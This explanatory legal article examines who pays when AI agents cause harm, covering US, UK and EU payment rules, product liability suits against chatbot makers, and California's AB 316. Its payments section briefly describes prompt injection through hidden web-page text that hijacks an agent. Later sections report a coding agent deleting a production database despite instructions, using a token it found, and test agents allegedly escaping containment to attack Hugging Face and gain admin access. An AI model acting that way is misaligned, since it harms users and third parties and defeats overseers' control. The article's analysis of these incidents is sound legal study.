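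A fraudster can also hijack an agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that the agent reads and follows as if they came from its user. If the instructions make the agent reveal the user's card details and the fraudster uses them, the user has a good case for a refund. The official comments to both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised if the person making it got the card or access device from the consumer through fraud. A bank might object that the fraudster tricked the software, not the user, but the user never chose to give the fraudster access.

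Suppose instead that the hidden text persuades the agent to pay a fake ticket shop itself. The fraudster never obtains the access device, and the consumer gave the agent access, so a bank could call a debit payment authorised. The comment on credit cards is wider, because it includes a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". A cardholder could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment by manipulating the agent, and could also dispute the charge because no tickets arrived.

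A credit card is therefore the safer choice for an agent under US law. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that Aaron Painter, head of the company Nametag, instead suggests using a separate current account with a limited balance. This protects the user by limiting what the agent can spend, whatever the law on refunds. With $400 in the account and no overdraft, the $1,900 payment would have failed.

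### What a signed payment record proves

In a dispute, the user's word may be the only evidence connecting his instructions to the payment. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, yet none links the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent permission weeks earlier to check out, and the shop can see that the permission is valid but not that it doesn't apply to this errand.

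Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a common format for recording what a user authorised. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes two kinds of cryptographically signed record. An Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, such as a price limit, a preferred shop and whether the purchase must be refundable. A Cart Mandate records the specific purchase. The user can approve that purchase directly, or the agent can make it within the limits of the Intent Mandate.

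In the ticket example, the Intent Mandate would list two tickets and a maximum of $400 for the pair. The Cart Mandate would list the chosen seats at $1,900. A program comparing the two could stop the purchase before payment. If the payment went through anyway, the buyer would have evidence of his limit that did not depend on his memory or the provider's private logs.

That evidence would help him most against the seller. A seller that receives a $400 limit along with a $1,900 order has reason to suspect a mistake. If the seller had also agreed to check such limits, the buyer could rely on the part of section 10 that covers agreed procedures. Both arguments require the seller to have received the limit, so a record that only the agent provider or the bank can see would not be enough.

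The evidence would help him less against the bank. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is liable even if he can prove that they broke his instructions. A perfect record of the $400 limit would therefore confirm that the agent lacked actual authority, but it would not get him a refund from the bank.

A signature also can't show that the software understood the user correctly. Suppose he says "up to $400" and means the total for both tickets, but the Intent Mandate records $400 for each. An $800 purchase would then match the record, and if he had approved the record without noticing the error, the record would be evidence against him. A request for "good seats" gives the software no figure to check a purchase against. The Fortune article recommends showing users the structured version of their request before the agent starts work, but people who approve things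 by reflex may miss an error there.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify what a user had delegated. According to the Fortune article, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's request to the shop's and payment service's records. The bill would make it easier to find out what happened in the ticket example, but knowing that the agent overspent would not settle who should pay.

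### Card networks, banks and the American Express guarantee

Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with its network. According to Goodwin, they must verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match it and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and permissions. A provider that follows network rules will probably avoid network fines, but its users can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

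Network rules also determine whether the bank or the merchant bears the cost of a refund. In a chargeback, the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which usually recovers it from the merchant. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a merchant can contest a chargeback for an allegedly unauthorised payment by proving that the customer authorised it, which is harder when software placed the order. The ticket seller could therefore lose $1,900 because of an error by someone else's agent. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass this risk to the agent provider, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power.

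On 14 April 2026, American Express announced a guarantee covering purchases that an AI agent makes by mistake, and it presented itself as the first card company to offer one, Payments Dive reports. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it the customer's authenticated purchase intent. The company would then protect eligible customers from "charges related to AI agent error", according to *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026).

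This seems meant for customers like the ticket buyer, provided his agent is registered and passed on the $400 limit. It is less clear whether he would get back the whole $1,900 or only the amount over $400, and whether he could keep the tickets. Merchants can also send American Express the contents of the shopping basket to help settle disputes, but Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that this is optional. A customer who asked for "good seats" would have more trouble showing that the agent had made an error.

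It is also unclear how much of the guarantee is in force. In November Kiplinger named American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases, but the company's page describes the protection as coming "in the future" and the rules for registering agents as still under development. Fortune (2026) noted that few people were shopping through agents when American Express announced the protection, so the promise probably cost the company little, but it will cost more if Muse's users start to rely on it.

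OpenAI makes a more limited promise, that a card's existing protections carry over to ChatGPT Wallet. If those protections do not cover an agent that overspends, the promise gives the ticket buyer no additional protection.

Law360 reports that major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of their customers' accounts. Two industry leaders cited in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) say that banks designed their fraud and identity checks for human customers. Blocking agents avoids disputes, but it also stops customers from using an agent that would have followed their instructions.

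A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). FIS, a payments technology company, instead told a congressional hearing on 2 December that the rules of whichever payment system the agent used should determine liability (PYMNTS, *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings*, 2026).

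FIS's approach has the advantage that banks and shops already know the rules, but those rules mainly divide losses among the customer, the bank and the merchant. In the ticket example, they would probably leave the loss with the buyer and would not apply to the company whose software ignored the limit. The New York attorney's approach would apply to that company, but neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z requires an agent provider to refund a user merely because its agent overspent.

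### The remaining claim against the provider

The ticket buyer would therefore have to sue the provider under ordinary contract or agency law. Goodwin considers this the main unsettled dispute in payments by AI agents and expects the result to depend on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records survive. All three favor the buyer if the logs show a $400 limit and a $1,900 payment. The provider would have a stronger defense if the buyer had tapped "approve" on a screen showing the total.

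He would ask for the extra $1,500, or for the full price if the tickets were useless to him. The provider's terms of service may limit or exclude that claim. Product liability law is unlikely to help with a pure economic loss. For a loss of this size, complaining to customer support is more realistic than suing, and a provider that wants people to trust its agent with a card may refund him voluntarily.

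### The UK and the EU

A British buyer might have a better claim against his bank. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank or other payment provider. People usually consent by entering a PIN or scanning a fingerprint. Someone who does this for a £1,900 payment is normally bound by it, even if an AI agent chose the tickets and filled in the form.

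In the ticket example, the buyer gave standing permission and did not see the total. If the law required a security check for that payment and nobody did one, a UK bank would generally have to refund him. The bank must also prove that it authenticated the payment properly, and it can refuse to refund an unauthorised payment only if it shows that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. US law gives him no comparable argument once he has given someone else access to his account.

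He could still lose in the UK. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks, has indicated that giving someone unrestricted use of a card and PIN may make that person's payments authorised. A bank could compare this to giving an AI agent standing permission to buy things. The bank could also write terms that treat the agent's order as the customer's consent.

The UK has a separate scheme that reimburses people whom fraudsters trick into authorising bank transfers. Coyle doubts that it works well when the fraudster deceives an AI agent, because the customer made no decision at the time and the tests for deception and carelessness were written for people.

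The UK regulations are based on an EU directive, so the rules on consent and authentication in EU countries are broadly similar. A buyer in France or Germany could also argue that he never approved a payment of €1,900. If that argument failed, the EU's new product liability rules would not help him. They cover software but exclude purely financial losses like his.

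## Product liability: from chatbot deaths to agent design

Product liability law makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, even to people who never bought it. That would suit the builder in the review example, who has no contract with the agent provider. So far, claimants have used it against AI companies mainly over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, and have made some progress in getting courts to treat AI apps as products. But agents are more likely to harm people's finances or reputations than their health, and US product liability law covers those losses poorly.

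### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app, which lets people chat with AI characters, was then rated suitable for ages twelve and over. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, talking mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, told one of the characters that he could "come home" to her, received an encouraging reply and killed himself.

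In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on a similar chatbot. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected Character A.I.'s output and that product liability law did not apply because Character A.I. was a service.

In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, let most of the claims proceed. Florida takes its strict liability rule from a Restatement section that lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products, and US courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products. One court had dismissed a mother's claim that a video game inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida trial court had treated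 Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver.

Conway found both sorts of complaint in Garcia's case. Garcia objected to what the characters had written about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The conversations may have harmed Sewell, but Conway reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

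This favors claimants, because almost any harmful output depends on some design choice. A defendant could also argue that a character's stutter is part of its expression, as it would be in a novel. Conway did not have to decide that, because she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

She also allowed a negligence claim, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. An agent provider that chooses when its product may post content or make payments is in much the same position.

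Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but it remained a defendant until the case ended. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses the theory that a company can be liable as a component maker if another firm builds the company's language model into a product. A model developer could face such a claim when a start-up's agent causes harm. The claimant would ordinarily have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer substantially participated in integrating it into the agent.

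A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that all the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's suit, along with four similar cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

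### The suits against OpenAI

Claims about how a system works have tended to get further in court than claims about what a company published, partly because they avoid Section 230, as Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the verdict as a landmark, but a negligence claim can succeed whether or not a platform is a product.

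Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending this focus on design from social media to AI chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) is more cautious because courts have typically treated software as a service.

The suits against OpenAI may test the point. In February 2026, a California judge brought together twelve of them under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, refused to pause a related federal suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. Seeborg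 was deciding only whether to wait for a state court, not whether ChatGPT is a product, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) makes clear.

OpenAI disputes causation as well as the law. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, the company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Causation should be simpler for many agent claims because no human decision comes between the software's output and the harm. If an agent spends $1,900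 on tickets, for example, a court does not have to decide whether it persuaded the user to buy them.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If Iowa's claim survives, it could produce evidence about how much testing an agent needs before release, which private claimants could also use.

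### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, as a lemonade bottle does when its glass is flawed. This kind of defect is rare in AI because all users of a given model run the same software. An agent that makes a false accusation once in 100,000 posts is unlike a batch with one bad bottle, because the same software wrote every post and its developer meant to release it. A user might have a manufacturing claim if the provider accidentally released an update with the agent's spending check switched off.

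A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every copy has it. In many states, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts usually judge this with a risk-utility test, which compares the harm the alternative would have prevented with its added expense and any loss of convenience or usefulness.

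In a hypothetical example, one agent-written post in 100,000 falsely accuses a named person of a crime and does $20,000 of harm, an average of 20 cents a post. If the user had to approve every post, and each approval took 30 seconds of time worth $30 an hour, approval would cost 25 cents a post, more than the harm it could prevent. A filter could instead hold only posts that accuse people of crimes. If it cost 1 cent a post to run, held one post in 500 for approval and caught 80% of the false accusations, it would prevent 16 cents of harm a post at a total cost of just over 1 cent. The builder would do better to argue for the filter than for approval of every post.

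The burden of proof varies by state. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under the consumer expectations test, which courts in some states also use, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An ordinary consumer surely expects an agent with a $400 limit not to spend $1,900, but may have no clear idea how often a model's output contains made-up facts.

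The Florida Attorney General relies on both tests in the complaint against OpenAI and adds that safer designs were feasible. But the alternatives listed in the complaint are vague, including a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" and more attention to the advice of OpenAI's own scientists. To persuade a jury, a claimant normally needs a specific design change and an expert who can explain how it would have worked.

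A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The claimant must also show that a warning would have changed what happened. Conway noted that people who ignore a product's warning label cannot blame their injury on its wording, but she did not require Garcia to show that she usually read warnings. In the review example, a clear warning might have led the homeowner to require approval for public posts. Warning the builder would not have helped, since he was not using the product. A warning is a poor substitute for a safer design that would have cost little.

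### The PocketOS deletion

An accident in April 2026 produced unusually good evidence about safer designs. PocketOS, a small company, makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model for a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix a problem with a password or similar credential by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

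Crane, the founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. The agent had used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation before deleting the data. The agent acted despite instructions not to take destructive steps unless the user asked, so Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits.

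Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what went on inside the model. The record of the command and the token's permissions would be more useful in court.

Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately. After the accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

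The dashboard's delay would be strong evidence against Railway, because the company had already built the safer design and Abdelwahab had described how delayed deletion worked in an earlier post. The later change to the API would be less useful to a claimant. In federal court, a claimant cannot use a company's later repair to prove that its product was defective, because allowing this might discourage repairs. The claimant can use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the company denies that it was. California's state courts are more willing to admit evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases.

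### Proving that an agent needed a safer design

For a consumer agent, confirmation before irreversible acts is the easiest safeguard to prove feasible, because OpenAI and Meta already use it. Causation is harder to prove, because the ticket buyer would have to show that he would have read the screen and refused, and the provider would reply that many users approve by reflex. A screen showing "$1,500 over your limit" would be a better alternative design than another ordinary "approve" button. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since nobody at PocketOS wanted it.

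A spending limit enforced outside the model would make causation very easy to prove, because the software would refuse the payment whatever the model decided. The claimant would still have to prove that the provider had recorded the $400 as the limit for the whole order and that its software could read the total, including fees.

Narrow permissions give an agent only the access it needs for the task. The claimant has to show that less access would have been enough and would have prevented the harm. The homeowner's agent could have asked for a refund with access to her email alone. The provider would answer that she chose to connect her review account, so the builder would have to challenge the default setting or the way the screen presented the choice. Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers had such a choice. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower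 tokens existed, but accepts that customers could not easily tell which one to choose and that the easiest route produced one with too much power. On this account, PocketOS made a mistake that Railway's design made likely.

Delayed posting would hold a public post in a queue, where the user could cancel it. The builder would have to prove that the homeowner would have checked the queue in time. Since she first heard of the review from his lawyer, he would need to propose a notification as well as a delay. A kitchen review can wait a day, but a reply to a restaurant that is holding a table cannot, so a delay only for public posts about named people would be easier to defend than a delay for every message.

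Logs are different because they record an error without preventing it. A missing log would seldom be a defect that caused the harm, unless the claimant could show that a live record would have alerted someone able to step in. Logs matter more as evidence of other facts, including whether the agent received the limit, which permission it used and whether the user saw a warning. If a company destroys its logs after learning of a claim, a court may let the jury assume that the logs would have hurt the company's case.

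Providers will often have offered the safeguard as an option. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), heard by New York's highest court, a reversing school bus had injured a driver. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but the bus company had not bought one. The court held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and can weigh the risks, and if the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal conditions of use. A bus company may meet this test, but an ordinary user who taps "don't ask me again" probably does not. The builder could argue that the provider had measured how often the model invents things, while the homeowner had no idea.

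A provider may also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. This argument has some weight under the risk-utility test, which covers only foreseeable risks, although a California statute bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. But the risk only has to be foreseeable in general terms, as in the negligence claim against MJ Rathbun's operator, and every provider knows that models sometimes state falsehoods and ignore instructions.

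### The economic loss rule

Even if the ticket buyer proved a defect, the product claim would probably fail. US product liability law mostly covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money has to rely on contract law. The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Faulty ship turbines damaged only themselves, and the companies chartering the ships lost money on repairs and delays. The Supreme Court rejected their product liability claim because a buyer can protect itself against that kind of loss through the price, a warranty or insurance.

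That reasoning partly fits the ticket buyer, who accepted the provider's terms but could hardly negotiate them, and does not fit the builder, who had no chance to bargain with the provider. Courts may also reject claims from strangers because financial losses can spread without limit. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses lost customers when residents moved away. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence, even though they had no contract with the gas company.

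Calling the agent a product is therefore not always in a claimant's interest. In Florida, the economic loss rule has applied only to product liability cases since a 2013 ruling by the state's Supreme Court. A Floridian who has lost money might do better to call the agent a service and sue in negligence, although the court would still need to find that the provider had a duty to prevent financial harm.

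The builder would argue that his reputation was damaged by a design defect, the agent's freedom to post without approval, which resembles the missing age check in *Garcia*. The provider would reply that the words of the review caused the harm, so the builder should sue for defamation and prove fault. The provider has constitutional support from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault for defamatory falsehoods about private people. A later case left some doubt about whether that rule applies to statements on purely private matters, and a court might or might not treat a review of a kitchen as purely private. The builder would avoid this problem if he could prove negligence, but product liability would then give him little advantage.

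### Whether lost data is property

If PocketOS had sued over the deletion, much would have depended on whether a database is property. If it is, the deletion damaged something other than the agent, and a product claim could cover the data and at least some of the losses that followed. If it isn't, PocketOS suffered a pure economic loss.

US courts have not agreed on whether the loss of data or software counts as property damage. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a computer company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped the programming from its machines, because it had lost the use of them. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither ruling decides what counts as property in a product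 liability claim, though a claimant could cite the first and a defendant the second.

PocketOS would have a second difficulty with Railway, which could argue that the data had become part of Railway's storage product. The data is probably better treated as separate property that PocketOS added later. In *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a net and other equipment an owner had added to a fishing boat were separate property, so the maker of the defective boat could be liable for their loss.

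The claim is also harder to make because Railway restored the data within days, so perhaps nothing was ever destroyed. On the Saturday, though, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. This temporary loss of use might count as damage under the Arizona court's reasoning, but under the appeals court's it would be only lost time and money. The rental firms' position is weaker still, since they had no contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and the deleted records were on PocketOS's account.

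The same uncertainty affects consumers whose agents delete their emails or family photographs. Even if a court treated the files as property, it would have to put a value on things that nobody else would buy. The EU's new product liability law avoids the question of whether files are property by listing destroyed data as a type of damage, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover PocketOS's loss.

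### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill before the US Senate, would remove much of this barrier. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so it could cover both the ticket buyer and the builder.

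Under the bill, a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to others. Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system, which would include the agent provider and the model developer. It also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a company could not avoid liability by saying it never planned them.

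The ticket buyer might still struggle to show that overspending makes an agent "unreasonably dangerous". He would have a stronger claim under the rule on promises if the provider had advertised that its agent keeps to a budget. To establish negligent design, a claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. But a jury could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which would help a builder who cannot see inside the model.

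The homeowner would be a deployer, which means anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes. She would be liable as a developer if she substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it, but the builder does not allege either. If the provider was before the court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss her from the case on request. If the provider was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the builder could hold her liable to the same extent as the provider. She could then claim the money back from the provider, but would recover nothing if it had no money. The text does not exempt consumers, though the sponsors may have had businesses in mind. The rule could also make people who run open-source agents, like MJ Rathbun's operator, liable if the software's developer was abroad.

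The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. The rule would apply to a provider's terms with its users and to a developer's contract with a business that deploys its model.

The sponsors argue that liability would change how companies design AI. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin said that by "opening the courtroom", the bill would force companies to develop products with safety in mind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that companies often prefer to get products to market quickly. Supporters quoted in the committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing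 Victims to Sue AI Companies* include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in more lawsuits.

According to Modern Action, a website that explains bills, critics fear that the bill would slow innovation, raise costs and create confusion over what "defective" and "reasonable care" mean. The complaint about vagueness is weaker, because courts already apply both terms to cars and medicines. Cost is a more serious concern for small developers, because the bill does not exempt them and someone who shares free software has no income from it to pay damages. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg also questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that occurred before it became law.

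### Federal pre-emption

Most product liability law is state law, which Congress can pre-empt, or override. The AI LEAD Act would do so only where a state's law conflicted with it, and states could keep or adopt stronger protections. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the Act as a minimum level of protection beneath the states' own rules, to which 38 states added about 100 AI measures in 2025.

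Other federal proposals have gone in the opposite direction. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters said companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules, while opponents said Congress would be removing state protections without replacing them. It was never clear how much the moratorium would have restricted ordinary lawsuits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned after the *Garcia* ruling that similar suits could overrun the AI industry, and noted that whether a moratorium would help depended on its final wording.

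In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a single federal framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state's product liability law, so companies would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to avoid liability under one. The states that sued OpenAI in 2026 filed in their own courts.

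The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows no progress since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

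## California's suit against OpenAI and its ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a statute usually called AB 316 has barred companies in California courts from defending themselves by arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over agents that attacked other organisations' computers during tests. The suit rests on older laws, but it may show how much difference AB 316 makes when a company says it did not expect what its agents did.

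### What AB 316 rules out

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the physical or virtual world, so it includes a consumer agent.

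When Assembly Member Maggy Krell introduced *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in January 2025, it covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI. The final version added anyone who modified AI, so it also covers start-ups that adapt another firm's model. The statute has no exemption for consumers, so it covers private users too. In the review example, neither the homeowner nor the agent provider could blame the agent's autonomy. The review site would not need that argument, since it only hosted the post.

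TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The Assembly still approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. One reason may be that the bill leaves most existing law alone. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

In an accident claim, a careless defendant can sometimes escape liability by blaming someone else's independent act. For example, if a roofer leaves a ladder against a house overnight and an arsonist climbs it and sets fire to the attic, the roofer will say that the arsonist caused the fire. AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming an AI agent in this way. Air Canada seemed to try a similar defense when it argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answer.

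The statute creates no new right to sue. The builder would still have to prove every element of his libel claim, including fault. Defendants keep their other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. *AB 316*, the California Legislature's analysis for the state Senate, explains that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

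The provider could therefore try to show that the builder's two customers cancelled for some other reason. It could also point to the homeowner's carelessness and ask the jury to assign her part of the blame.

Foreseeability is the defence most likely to weaken the ban. A provider that can't argue that the AI acted by itself can still argue that it had no reason to expect what the AI did, and a competent lawyer will make that argument instead. The ban still matters because this argument depends on evidence. The claimant can ask for the provider's test results and records of earlier incidents, and can show what the provider's competitors already knew.

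### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. According to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, over about two and a half days in July. The agents were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

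Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. Another group allegedly obtained administrator access to important OpenAI systems.

He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Press reports described this as 80 "loss of control" incidents, and Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that the Guardian did not explain what they were. The number does not show how many outsiders were harmed, because an agent could exceed its limits without reaching anyone else's computer.

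The details may come out only in court. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigations.

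### Nuisance and deception

A public nuisance is a harm to a whole community, such as factory fumes that drift across a town. The state can ask a court to make the factory stop without proving how much any one resident has lost. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

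The Hugging Face attack is over, so Bonta has to persuade the court that the danger continues, which is probably why he lists so many other incidents. He also has to fit software into a doctrine made for fumes and blocked roads. A California appeals court extended that doctrine in 2017 by holding paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI is more like a factory that emits fumes than like the paint companies, because it ran the tests itself. A provider whose customers direct its agents could argue that it only supplied a product, but that argument is weaker if the agents run on the provider's own servers, as Dots do.

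The state's other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. He needs to show that such statements were likely to deceive people, but not that any customer relied on them.

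A court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation of that law, so the total depends on how it counts violations. The maximum would be $2.5 million if it counted 1,000 separate misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had each seen one. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The penalties would go to the government, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for its losses.

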